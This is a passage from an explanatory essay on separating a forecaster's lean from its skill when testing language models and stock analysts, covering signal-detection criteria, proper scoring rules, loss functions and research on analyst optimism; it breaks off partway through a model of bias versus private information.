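When forecasters must answer "up" or "down", a tiny difference in skill can produce a large difference in answers. If 53% of stocks rise and only accuracy counts, an unbiased forecaster with no skill should say "up" every time, while one with a $d'$ of 0.1 should say it 89% of the time. The second forecaster's accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points higher, so no realistic test would detect the skill that causes the 11-point gap in how often they say "up".

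These figures come from the best criterion for a forecaster who wants to be right as often as possible,

$$c^* = -\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The forecaster should say "up" unless the evidence for a fall is strong enough to outweigh the base rate. Weak evidence seldom is, so a less skilled forecaster should say "up" more often. The share of "up" calls drops from 100% with no skill to 73% at a $d'$ of 0.2, where accuracy is 54.7%. An unbiased forecaster with slight skill could therefore look less bullish than an unbiased one with none. The problem mostly goes away if half the stocks rise or if the models give probabilities, because well-calibrated probabilities average 53% at any level of skill.

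Even when nobody can predict the outcome, a model's answers can depend on other abilities, such as recognising that the question is unpredictable or using a base rate correctly. Laubrock told models how common AI-written texts were and measured how far this moved their answers. Models with only the first stage of training adjusted too little, and most of those with further training adjusted too much. Two models given the same 53% base rate could therefore answer differently because they handle base rates differently, even if neither has a preference for gains.

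4. The one-sidedness comes from the model and not from the wording or the answer format.

Models' leanings depend heavily on how the tester phrases the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rephrasing questions as yes-or-no questions significantly changed the answers of five models, across nine tasks and three languages. Model A's 70% might therefore reflect a habit of agreeing with the question.

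*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 13 models under eight families of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompts affected which way the models leaned more than how well they could tell cases apart. Even the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both the criterion and the sensitivity in Cacioli's experiment.

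Dong and colleagues separated a leaning from a preference for one word by asking each question again in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant using it. Suppose a model has a real reluctance to act, $\tau_d$, and a preference for the word "No", $b$. The original wording measures $\tau_d + b$ and the reversed wording measures $\tau_d - b$, so half the sum gives the reluctance and half the difference gives the word preference. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for "No". The other 12 were still cautious after the correction.

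The same method works for stocks. Suppose Model A says "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether a share will rise, and 50% of the time when asked whether it will fall. Then $c$ is −0.52 for the first wording and 0 for the second. Half of the apparent optimism in the first wording (−0.26) would come from a lean towards gains, and the other half from a preference for answering "yes".

There is also direct evidence that models' internal workings affect the lean. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answered. On the software-tool benchmark, this raised a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of tool use from 37% to 55% with the prompt unchanged. They then trained four models to imitate the altered versions of themselves, which shifted the criterion lastingly without a significant change in sensitivity.

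5. What the answers reveal is stable enough to count as a disposition.

A model can lean one way throughout one test and another way in the next. Dong and colleagues found that models' criteria were very consistent within their test but didn't reliably predict the same models' criteria on other benchmarks. Sensitivity carried over better, to three of the four benchmarks they compared.

A lean might also change when a model is updated. An earlier release of Mistral-Small-24B had a criterion of +2.18 on Dong and colleagues' scale, which means it was reluctant to approve actions. A later release with the same number of parameters had a criterion of −1.10, which means it approved them too readily. Whether a lean in stock forecasts also appears in other kinds of task would have to be tested separately.

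Some evidence suggests that people's answers to noisy material reflect lasting traits. *You Don't See What I See* found that people with certain personality traits were more likely to see something in a noisy image when nothing was there. But they were also worse at detecting things that were there. Their false sightings could come from noisier perception, so the result doesn't cleanly separate disposition from ability.

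Even a stable $c$ doesn't show what causes the lean. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this point about human perception in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. Model A might slightly overestimate every company's prospects, or it might estimate them accurately but need less evidence to say "up". Either way, more stocks clear the threshold and $c$ is the same. Both would count as dispositions in the broad sense used here, but a developer who wanted to remove the lean would need to know which one was causing it.

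### Finding out what drives the answers

Two models can give the same share of "up" answers in different ways. Suppose half of the 400 stocks went up last month. Model A might say "up" for 90% of those and 50% of the rest, while a third model, C, says it for 70% of each group. Both say "up" 70% of the time overall and have a $c$ of −0.52, but only A's answers follow recent prices. A tester has to relate the answers to features of the input to see this difference.

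The classic demonstration comes from Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*. They showed people images of pure visual noise, like the static on an untuned television. The observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Gosselin and Schyns used the pattern of answers to reconstruct what the observers had been looking for.

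Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, explain how the method works. The experimenter tells observers that half of the images contain a hidden S, though none does. Observers compare each image with their memory of the letter, and the images that happen to match it slightly better get more "yes" answers. The experimenter then correlates the colour of each pixel, black or white, with the observer's answers. A pixel that affects the decision tends to be black more often in one set of images, "yes" or "no", than in the other. Together, these pixels form a blurry picture of what the observer had in mind.

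There is a simple mathematical reason why this works. Suppose an observer gives each feature $x_j$ of the input a weight $w_j$, adds up the results and says "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are normally distributed, independent of each other and equally variable, then on average

$$\bar{x}_{j,\text{yes}} - \bar{x}_{j,\text{no}} \propto w_j.$$

The difference between the average "yes" input and the average "no" input therefore recovers the weights, up to a constant. The experimenter doesn't need a correct answer for any image.

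In a later version of the experiment, described in Discover magazine, five volunteers each judged more than 10,000 random patterns. They reported a face in 44% of them and were shocked to learn afterwards that there had never been one. The patterns they chose contain much more information than the 44% figure, which alone would suggest a slight lean towards "no face", since they had been told to expect a face in half of the patterns.

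This approach requires many trials. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* notes that methods using only noise typically needed thousands of trials per person. Adding noise to a blurred picture of a face reduced this to several hundred. Schyns and colleagues explain that realistic images have too many pixels, and that random combinations of them almost never resemble a nose or a mouth. They recommend varying meaningful features instead, such as the shape of a face, though this requires assuming in advance which features matter.

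Stock forecasts suit this second approach because a tester can vary last month's return, company size, industry and the tone of the description. Random strings of letters would reveal little about how a model judges companies. Among real companies, these features are correlated. Large companies get more press coverage, for instance, so a preference for size could look like a preference for fame. A regression can separate the two only if enough companies have one without the other. Assigning the features at random avoids this problem, but the resulting companies are fictional and have no returns to compare the forecasts with.

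Real features may also contain a little information, unlike the noise in Gosselin and Schyns's experiment. For instance, recent winners tend to keep winning, which is a reason to give past returns some weight. Giving them more weight than the historical pattern can justify would be evidence of extrapolation.

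## What an unbiased forecaster would answer

Model A's answer is "up" for 70% of the stocks. Whether that is too often depends on how the tester words the question and scores the answer. Suppose 51% of stocks rise in a typical month, and a forecaster knows nothing about a stock except that it is typical. The forecaster could honestly answer "up", "51%", "+0.8%" or "+0.3%", and each is the right answer to a different question.

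### Calling the direction

If the tester counts only correct calls, the best policy is again to say "up" every time. Saying "up" for 51% of the stocks lowers the expected accuracy from 51% to 50.02%, even though it looks more balanced. Model A says "up" for 70% of them, which gives an expected accuracy of 50.4%. Its 400 answers therefore look optimistic by 19 percentage points when compared with the base rate, but pessimistic by 30 points when compared with the best policy.

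A forecaster with a little skill should say "up" less often than one with none. An unbiased forecaster who can reach 51.7% accuracy should say "up" for 70% of the stocks, as A does. Because 400 stocks are too few to rule out that A has this much skill, the 70% doesn't by itself prove that A is optimistic.

This benchmark answer is also fragile. If the base rate were 49%, the best policy would be to say "down" every time. A small difference in costs has the same effect. If a wrong "up" costs $k$ times as much as a wrong "down", "up" is the better call only when the chance of a rise is above

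$$\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If each stock has a 51% chance of rising, and wrongly predicting a gain is $k$ times as bad as missing one, "up" is the better answer only while $k$ is below about 1.04. An unbiased forecaster who thinks wrongly predicting a gain is 5% worse than missing one should therefore say "down" for all 400 stocks.

### Asking for a probability

Probabilities avoid this jump if the tester scores them properly. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the probability they believe. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the reported probability $r$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. If the true chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

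$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $r = p$. With $p = 0.51$, reporting 51% gives an expected penalty of 0.250, 70% gives 0.286, and 100% gives 0.490.

Some sensible-looking rules are improper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome, instead of the squared gap. If the true probability is 51%, the average penalty is 0.4998 for reporting 51% and 0.49 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

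Under a proper scoring rule, the benchmark answer moves from 49% to 51% when the base rate does, instead of from "always down" to "always up". But reporting 55% for every stock when the base rate is 51% raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, which is too little to detect in the scores from 400 stocks. The average reported probability is a better check, because a four-point tilt is easy to see there.

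### Mean, median and mode

When the task is to forecast the return itself, the benchmark answer depends on the loss function, the rule that sets how heavily each kind of error is penalized. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes the two standard cases for stock returns, in which the benchmark answer is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

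A forecaster scored on absolute error should give the median. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error when the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount when the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the average error until half of the outcomes fall below it. Squared error gives large misses extra weight, which moves the best forecast towards the longer tail of the distribution, to the mean, where the errors average zero. A forecaster scored only on whether the forecast almost exactly matches the outcome should give the mode, the most likely value.

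The mean, median and mode are equal in a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. But returns on individual stocks are skewed, because a share can lose at most 100% but can gain far more. Suppose a stock has an expected return of 10% a year and a volatility of 35%, and its returns follow a log-normal distribution, a simple model with a long upper tail.

| | Next month | Next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
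| Mean | +0.8% | +10.0% |
| Median | +0.3% | +3.5% |
| Mode | −0.7% | −8.5% |
| Chance of a rise | 51% | 54% |

Three forecasters with identical beliefs about this stock could predict a gain of 10%, a gain of 3.5% and a loss of 8.5% for the coming year, and none of them would be biased.

People do seem to differ in whether they report their mean, median or mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, point out that most economic surveys don't specify which one to give. The New York Federal Reserve, for example, asks, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Using nearly 4,000 answers about income, Dimitriadis and colleagues could reject the idea that people were reporting their mean or median, but not that they were reporting their mode. The Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts of economic growth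 looked like means.

A prompt that asks a language model what a stock will return leaves the same thing open, and the tester's software also has to turn the model's probabilities for many possible answers into one number. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) treats the model's greedy answer (the most likely token at each step), its mean and its median as separate quantities. According to *Decoding-based Regression* (2025), a search for the most likely answer approximates the mode, while a few extreme samples can distort the mean. So a tester who takes the most likely answer and one who averages 100 samples could report different biases for the same model.

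### How large a forecast should be

An unbiased forecast of a nearly unpredictable return is also very small. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) had forecasting models predict hourly returns on 1,000 US stocks, and the predictions were almost flat. When the models used the same procedure to predict the same stocks' trading volume, which is much more predictable, the flatness largely disappeared.

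Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Let $y$ be a return and $\hat y$ a forecast of it, both measured from their averages. Multiplying the forecast by some number $s$ makes it bolder or more timid, and the $s$ that minimises squared error is

$$s^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat y, y)}{\text{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

After this rescaling, the spread of the forecasts relative to the spread of the returns is

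$$\frac{\text{sd}(s^*\hat y)}{\text{sd}(y)} = |\text{corr}(\hat y, y)| \le \sqrt{R^2_{\max}},$$

where $R^2_{\max}$ is the largest share of the variation that anyone with the same information could explain. An R² of 0.4%, like that of the best network for monthly stock returns, gives a ceiling of 0.063. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed, the median ratio of a forecast's size to the size of the return that follows is also about 0.06. When returns typically stray 10 percentage points from their average, the best forecasts typically stray about 0.6 points. Forecasts this small are not a sign of timidity.

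Suppose a forecaster has just as much information but makes forecasts as spread out as the returns themselves. The mean squared error is then 87% larger than it would be from forecasting the average return every time. If the forecaster shrinks each forecast to 6% of its size, the error is 0.4% smaller than the constant forecast's. A model that makes bold forecasts may therefore have a terrible out-of-sample R² even though its forecasts contain some information about returns. The tester can measure this boldness separately, as a departure from the benchmark answer.

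When forecasts are small, the share that are positive can also differ from the share of stocks that rise. If the average monthly return is 0.8% and the best forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 90% of the forecasts will be positive, even though only 51% of stocks rise. If the forecaster reports medians instead, about two-thirds will be positive. A tester who asks for returns and counts the positive ones could easily mistake either result for optimism.

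If past prices contain no information about future ones, the best forecast under squared error is a flat line for the price and zero for the return, as *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) shows under standard assumptions. If stocks rise on average, the best return forecast is that average instead of zero. A forecaster can predict a return near zero and still be very unsure of it. For the stock in the table, an unbiased forecaster would predict +0.8% for the month, with an 80% chance that the return falls between −12% and +14%.

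The ceiling holds only if large errors are penalized. When Wan and colleagues trained models only to rank stocks correctly, the ranking improved, but the forecasts became more than 20 times as spread out as the actual returns. The training scored forecasts by correlation, which doesn't depend on their scale, so nothing discouraged the extra spread.

### Optimism or a different cost of error

Much of the evidence on forecasters with unknown loss functions comes from stock analysts, whose earnings forecasts are too high on average. Gu and Wu (2003) argued that this could happen even if analysts' beliefs are unbiased. Suppose a company earns $1 per share in nine quarters out of ten and loses $1 in the tenth, for instance because it writes off a failed investment. The mean is $0.80 and the median is $1. An analyst minimising absolute error should forecast $1 every time. That forecast is exactly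 right 90% of the time, but on average it is 20 cents too high.

*Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts* (Basu and Markov, 2004) applied the same idea to another criticism of analysts, that they fail to make full use of public information. Earlier studies had checked whether such information predicted analysts' errors using ordinary regressions, which assume squared-error loss. Basu and Markov reproduced most of the earlier findings of inefficiency with that method, but the inefficiency almost disappeared when they used a regression that minimises absolute errors.

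Both arguments keep the loss symmetric, so that forecasting a dollar too much is as bad as forecasting a dollar too little. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, let the two costs differ. If $e$ is the outcome minus the forecast, the simplest version of their loss function is

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,|e| & \text{if } e \ge 0 \text{ (forecast too low)} \\ (1-\alpha)\,|e| & \text{if } e < 0 \text{ (forecast too high).} \end{cases}$$

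Raising the forecast by a small step now costs $1-\alpha$ whenever the outcome lands below it and saves $\alpha$ whenever the outcome lands above. The two balance when a share $\alpha$ of the possible outcomes lies below the forecast, so the best forecast is the $\alpha$-quantile,

$$f^* = F^{-1}(\alpha),$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome is $x$ or less. With $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the median.

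Suppose monthly returns on the stock market are normally distributed with an average of 0.7% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. A forecaster with $\alpha = 0.5$ predicts +0.7%. One with $\alpha = 0.6$, who considers a forecast that is too low 1.5 times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount, predicts +1.8%. One with $\alpha = 0.4$ predicts −0.4%. An optimist who weighs both errors equally but believes that the average return is 1.8% makes the same forecasts as the forecaster with $\alpha = 0.6$, and therefore the same errors, so no amount of data on outcomes will distinguish the two.

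Unpredictability makes this problem worse. With normally distributed errors, the shift away from the mean is $z(\alpha)$ times their standard deviation. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the shift is 1.1 percentage points for the market. For a single stock with a standard deviation of 10%, it is 2.5 points, about three times the average monthly return. If forecasters could predict the return to within half a point, the same preference would shift their forecasts by only about 0.1 points. Near-unpredictable tasks therefore rule out skill as an explanation for a tilt, but they also increase the tilt that the loss function can produce.

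Elliott and colleagues work backwards from the errors to $\alpha$. If the forecaster uses information well, then for any variable $v$ that was known at the time,

$$E\big[v\,(\mathbf{1}\{e<0\} - \alpha)\big] = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{e<0\}$ is 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. With $v = 1$, the estimate of $\alpha$ is simply the share of forecasts that were too high. Some value of $\alpha$ will fit any constant lean, so this can't test for bias. But adding a second variable, such as last month's return, makes a test possible. Suppose 60% of the forecasts were too high overall, but 75% were too high after a rise and 45% after a fall. No single $\alpha$ fits both groups, and a fixed loss function of this kind can't explain the pattern. Extrapolation could.

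Patton and Timmermann show that a tester can check forecasts without knowing the shape of the loss function, by making assumptions about how the outcomes behave. For example, suppose only the average return changes from month to month, while the spread around it stays the same. Any fixed loss function that depends only on the error then shifts every forecast by the same amount, so a shift that varies must have another cause.

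*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied the squared-error version of the method to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth. Of these, 90 forecast too little growth on average. A standard test rejected the combination of rational forecasts and symmetric loss for close to 30% of the forecasters, at a level where chance alone would give 5%. When the test allowed asymmetric loss, the rejection rate fell to about 5%. Most estimates of $\alpha$ were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest preference for erring on the low side was usually enough to explain the forecasts.

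This doesn't prove that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that tests on so few forecasts per person would often miss real mistakes. They also calculate that if the loss is asymmetric enough, the standard test is very unlikely to detect even a large bias, because the asymmetry and the bias can cancel out.

*Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?* (Clatworthy, Peel and Pope, 2005) is one of several replies to the median explanation of analysts' optimism that used the same tools. If analysts forecast the median, their average error should depend on the skewness of earnings but not on their variance, whereas with asymmetric loss it should depend on both. In 79,653 quarterly results from 4,335 companies, the variance of past errors helped to predict the next error even after the paper controlled for skewness. Variance and skewness were so closely related in these data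 that skewness may have been standing in for variance in Gu and Wu's results. Neither explains much, since the regression with variance and the control variables accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors.

Markov later moved towards asymmetric loss. In *Loss Function Asymmetry and Forecast Optimality*, Markov and Tan (2006) tested late-quarter forecasts from 2,489 analysts. At the 5% level, tests that assume symmetric absolute loss rejected efficient forecasting for 6% to 8% of the analysts, and tests that assume squared error rejected it for 11% to 16%. Tests that assume asymmetric absolute loss rejected it for less than 5%.

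An extra parameter will usually improve the fit, so Markov and Tan looked for evidence that $\alpha$ measured something real. Analysts with similar values tended to work for the same firm, and those whose value differed from their firm's were more likely to leave. Both patterns would be expected if $\alpha$ reflected employers' incentives, though it could also reflect a habit of optimism shared within each firm.

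A single loss function may not describe even one group of analysts. In *On the Term Structure of Loss Preference Asymmetry in Earnings Forecasts*, Christodoulakis, Lee and colleagues (2007) found that the average $\alpha$ implied pessimism for forecasts one quarter ahead, neutrality at two quarters and optimism at three and four. At longer horizons, they also more often rejected the joint hypothesis that analysts have asymmetric loss and forecast efficiently. Asymmetric loss can therefore explain much of analysts' apparent bias, but probably not all of it.

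Gu and Wu's median argument requires a long lower tail, which puts the median above the mean. But stock returns have a long upper tail, so their median is below the mean, and a model that forecasts the median will look too pessimistic to a tester who compares its answers with the average return. For the stock in the table, the difference is about half a percentage point a month. Reporting the median therefore can't explain forecasts that are too high, but asymmetric loss still can.

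### A prompt that names no costs

A prompt such as "What will this stock return over the next month?" specifies neither a loss function nor which kind of average to report. The model has to supply both, and its training doesn't settle either choice. Language models first learn to predict text by minimising cross-entropy, which Wan and colleagues list as a strictly proper scoring rule. But here it rewards accurate probabilities for what people write about stocks rather than for the returns themselves. Later training on human ratings may also teach a model that some errors annoy people more than others.

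If such a model predicts +1.8% for a market that returns 0.7% on average, it may believe in higher returns, or it may act as if missing a gain were worse than missing a loss. This ambiguity is only a minor problem for separating disposition from competence, because neither explanation involves skill at predicting returns, and either would count as a disposition if it were stable. Two models that differ in this way on the same prompt differ in disposition. But calling the higher forecast "optimism" assumes the first explanation without evidence.

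Stating the loss function in the prompt leaves fewer possible explanations for a model's answer. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (2025) argues that testers must disclose the loss function in advance, because changing it can reverse the ranking of two models. If the prompt states that the score is the squared error, the benchmark answer is the mean. If the model's answer is still +1.8%, it has either overestimated the mean or not applied the scoring rule.

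Asking for the probability of a rise as well as the expected return can show whether forecasters believe their forecast or have shaded it. A forecaster who believes the average return is 0.7% but reports 1.8% should still put the chance of a rise at 56%, while one who believes it is 1.8% should say 66%. This assumes that both know how much returns vary and that neither shades the probability too. To discourage that shading, the prompt should also say that the probability will be scored with a proper scoring rule.

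## Analyst optimism and how it varies with predictability

Economists have spent decades measuring bias in stock analysts' published forecasts, which anyone can check against actual results. Most studies cover "sell-side" analysts, who work for brokerage firms and write research for investors. Their forecasts tend to be too high, and several studies report that this optimism is greater for companies whose results are harder to predict. Uncertainty may expose a bias that is harder to see when the evidence is clear. But it may also give analysts more reason to be optimistic, in which case a test on unpredictable material would partly measure their response to incentives.

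### Earnings, target prices and recommendations

Analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, set a target for its share price (usually a year ahead), and recommend buying, holding or selling the stock. Earnings are by far the easiest of these to get right. *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias* (Eames and Glover, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the consensus forecast and actual earnings, both measured relative to the share price, for 73,815 quarterly results from 1984 to 1996. The forecasts therefore explain about 87% of the variation in earnings, while the best network's forecasts explain 0.4% of the variation in monthly stock returns. Even the earnings these studies call "unpredictable" are usually much more predictable than returns.

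Dividing an analyst's target price by today's price gives the return the analyst expects. *Expectations in the Cross Section* (Loudis, 2019) found that the median return implied by analysts' targets was 1.38% a month, while the median actual return was 0.91%. This gap is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because analysts who honestly reported mean returns could produce one of this size. For the stock in the earlier table of means and medians, the mean monthly return was about half a percentage point above the median.

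The same problem affects another common finding, that share prices fall short of analysts' targets more than half the time. If an analyst set the target for that stock at its mean expected price, the stock would still end the year below it about 57% of the time.

The pattern across companies is better evidence of error. Loudis compared analysts' expected returns with the returns that 15 company characteristics had historically predicted. Analysts had the direction wrong for 11 of the 15. For example, they expected cheap "value" stocks to do worse than expensive "growth" stocks, although value stocks had historically done better.

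Recommendations are similar to the "up" and "down" calls of Models A and B, but it is unclear what benchmark to compare them with. On the usual five-point scale, 1 means "strong buy", 3 means "hold" and 5 means "sell". *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?* (Michel and Pandes, 2012) reports a sample average of 2.19, close to "buy", but an analyst who covers only promising companies could honestly give such ratings. Recommendations can also conflict with other forecasts for the same stock. *Analyst Bias and Mispricing* (Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov, 2023) cites research showing that target prices are most inflated for stocks that are overpriced according to known return predictors, and that these targets often contradict the recommendations.

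### Does optimism grow as predictability falls?

Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998), in *Earnings Predictability and Bias in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, studied annual forecasts from Value Line, an independent research publisher. They averaged each company's forecast error over five years and compared it with two measures of how predictable the company's earnings were. Forecasts were more optimistic for companies that were less predictable by either measure.

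Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, found the same pattern in brokerage analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings, using only forecasts made in the 90 days before the quarter ended. He measured unpredictability by how much a company's weekly share returns varied after removing the effect of market-wide movements.

The largest difference comes from Grinblatt and colleagues, who used 245,310 monthly observations of 2,634 US companies from 1986 to 2016. The average consensus forecast was 35% above actual earnings for the fifth of companies with the worst credit ratings, and 5% above for the fifth with the best. However, they divided each error by the size of actual earnings, and companies in financial trouble often earn very little. A forecast that is 10 cents too high counts as a 5% error if the company earns $2 a share, but as a 33% error if it earns 30 cents. Another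 limitation is that credit ratings measure the risk of default, which isn't the same as unpredictability.

Eames and Glover reached the opposite conclusion about short-horizon forecasts. They started with Lim's method and his period, 1984 to 1996, then extended the data to 2007, giving 182,367 quarterly results. They also tried controlling for forecast or actual earnings. The table converts their results into the change in forecast error, in cents per $100 of share price, when unpredictability is one standard deviation higher. A positive number means more optimism.

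| Added control | 1984–1996 | 1984–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Forecast earnings | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Actual earnings | −6.3 | −5.4 |

The first row reproduces Lim's finding for the period he studied, but the effect is only about a tenth of the average bias at the time. In the longer period the sign reverses (−0.4), though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.072). Eames and Glover found no significant relationship in either 1997 to 2000 or 2001 to 2007 when they looked at them separately.

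The much larger numbers in the bottom row are hard to interpret, because actual earnings are what the analysts were trying to forecast. Suppose analysts expect a stable company to earn $2 a share and a volatile one to earn $1, and neither forecast is biased. If both companies happen to earn $1.50, the forecast was 50 cents too high for the stable company and 50 cents too low for the volatile one. Comparing companies with the same actual earnings therefore makes forecasts for the volatile ones look pessimistic. In Eames and Glover's data, less predictable companies did have lower earnings, so this problem probably explains part of the result. Eames and Glover acknowledge the problem, which is why they also controlled for forecast earnings.

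Eames and Glover also replaced Lim's measure with a Value Line ranking based on how much a company's quarterly earnings had changed from one year to the next. This ranking measures unpredictable earnings more directly. With it, forecasts were more pessimistic for less predictable companies in both periods, even without a control for earnings. But the ranking was available for only 16,865 of the results from 1984 to 1996, and Lim's measure also showed more pessimism for less predictable companies in those same results. The reversal in that period therefore seems to come from which companies had a ranking rather than from the more direct measure.

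Das and colleagues found more optimism using the same Value Line measure, but they studied annual forecasts. The forecast horizon may explain much of the disagreement. In *Man vs. Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020) found that analysts' average error rose from about 3 cents a share for forecasts one quarter ahead to about 38 cents for forecasts two years ahead. Optimism and unpredictability thus seem to be correlated in long-range forecasts, but in forecasts made shortly before results the correlation is small at best and may have reversed.

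The measured bias also depends on whether a study uses the mean or the median. In Eames and Glover's full sample, the mean forecast was 1 cent too high per $100 of share price, while the median forecast was 3 cents too low. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, argue that small asymmetries in the distribution of errors can exaggerate or hide apparent bias, which helps explain why studies of analysts disagree so often.

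### Why uncertainty might encourage optimism

Both Lim and Das et al. favour the explanation that analysts are optimistic to gain access to managers. Managers know things about their company that aren't in public data, and they may tell more to analysts who flatter them. In Lim's model, analysts accept some upward bias in exchange for information that makes their forecasts more accurate overall.

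A simplified version of the argument shows why optimism would then grow with uncertainty. Suppose an analyst's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and raising the forecast by $b$ dollars brings enough information from managers to cut that variance by a proportion $kb$. The expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2(1 - kb),$$

which is smallest when

$$b^* = \frac{k\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With $k = 1$, 10 cents of flattery removes 10% of the variance in the analyst's errors. The best amount of flattery is half a cent for a company where those errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and 8 cents for one where the standard deviation is 40 cents. The analyst inflates the second forecast more because private information improves a forecast more when public information is poor, even though the analyst only wants to be accurate and is no more hopeful about the second company.

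But managers don't always want high forecasts. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001) describe an "earnings guidance game" in which managers talk analysts down to a target that the company can beat. Managers care about this most when they are about to sell shares and want a high price. Eames and Glover argue that analysts rely more on such guidance when a company's earnings are hard to predict, which would explain why short-horizon forecasts for these companies are more pessimistic. They also cite Ke and Yu (2006), who found that analysts who moved from early optimism to late pessimism made more accurate forecasts, especially when earnings were hard to predict. The same wish to please managers could therefore push forecasts up a year ahead and down just before the results.

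Since October 2000, a US rule called Regulation FD has prohibited companies from giving important information to selected analysts before everyone else. If the access explanation is right, and analysts had been trading optimism for private information, the rule should have weakened the link between optimism and unpredictability. Eames and Glover found no significant change, but the link had already almost disappeared by the late 1990s.

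Brokerage firms have their own reasons to prefer optimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, note that optimistic forecasts attract new buyers and so earn trading commissions, whereas few investors will bet on a fall. They also describe a survey in which about 30 investment professionals favoured conflicts of interest over cognitive bias or selective coverage as the cause of analysts' optimism. The wish to win investment-banking clients is one such conflict, but the evidence for it is mixed. Michel and Pandes cite a study that found less optimism among analysts whose firms had underwritten the company's shares than among analysts at firms with no underwriting business. Uncertainty could strengthen either incentive, because an inflated forecast does less harm to an analyst's reputation when everyone expects large errors.

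Selective coverage could produce the same pattern without any dishonest forecasts. Analysts who dislike a stock often stop covering it, so the published average leaves out the most negative opinions. Suppose analysts' opinions of a company's earnings are normally distributed around the right answer, and anyone more than one standard deviation below it doesn't publish a forecast. The average of the remaining forecasts is then too high by 0.29 standard deviations, which is about 3 cents if the standard deviation is 10 cents and nearly 12 cents if it is 40. Analysts usually disagree more about unpredictable companies, so the consensus for those companies would look more optimistic even if every analyst were honest and their opinions were right on average.

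Investor sentiment may also affect analysts' optimism. Hribar and McInnis (2012), in *Investor Sentiment and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors*, found that when sentiment was high, forecasts of next year's earnings and of long-term growth became relatively more optimistic for hard-to-value companies. Their additional tests suggested that this bias was unlikely to be strategic. If they are right, a study that covers only a few years of high sentiment could mistake temporary optimism for a lasting tendency.

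The most recent evidence suggests that analysts react slowly to news. In *Expectation Bias and Short-term Momentum* (February 2026), Cheng Gao, Siyuan Ma and Peixuan Yuan trained a machine-learning model to predict analysts' errors from 70 publicly available characteristics of each company. Their data covered 19,915 US companies from 1986 to 2022. Stocks with the most optimistic predicted errors had lost 3.95% on average over the previous twelve months, while those with the most pessimistic had gained 31.40%. The investment writer Larry Swedroe summarises the paper in *When Analysts Get It Wrong*.

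Slow updating would produce this pattern, because it leaves forecasts too high after bad news and too low after good news. An analyst who always updates slowly could have an average error of zero, but would look optimistic in any sample with a lot of bad news. Companies with the worst credit ratings are likely to be such a sample, so slow updating may account for some of the difference that Grinblatt and colleagues found.

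Eames and Glover's figures also suggest that recent news matters more for analysts' optimism than unpredictability does. In their basic regression for 1984 to 1996, share performance that was one standard deviation worse over the previous year went with about 5 cents more optimism per $100 of share price. The corresponding figure for unpredictability was 1 cent.

Gao, Ma and Yuan also applied their model to companies that no analyst covered, using industry averages in place of the missing analyst data. According to Swedroe, stocks with high predicted optimism did worse than those with low predicted optimism by 1.25 percentage points a month, compared with 0.92 for covered companies. He takes this to mean that people in general react slowly to news, whether or not they have an analyst's incentives. But these companies have no analyst forecasts, so there are no analyst errors to check. The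 result shows that the model predicts returns, and past returns are among the 70 characteristics it uses. Gao, Ma and Yuan report that known predictors don't explain the result, which makes slow reaction more plausible.

### Separating bias from information

An analyst whose forecast is higher than a statistical model's may be optimistic or may know something that the model doesn't. Let $m$ be the forecast that public information supports, $i$ the effect of the analyst's private information, $b$ the bias and $u$ the part of the outcome that nobody could foresee. The analyst's forecast $F$ and the outcome $y$ are then

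$$F = m + i + b, \qquad y = m + i + u.$$

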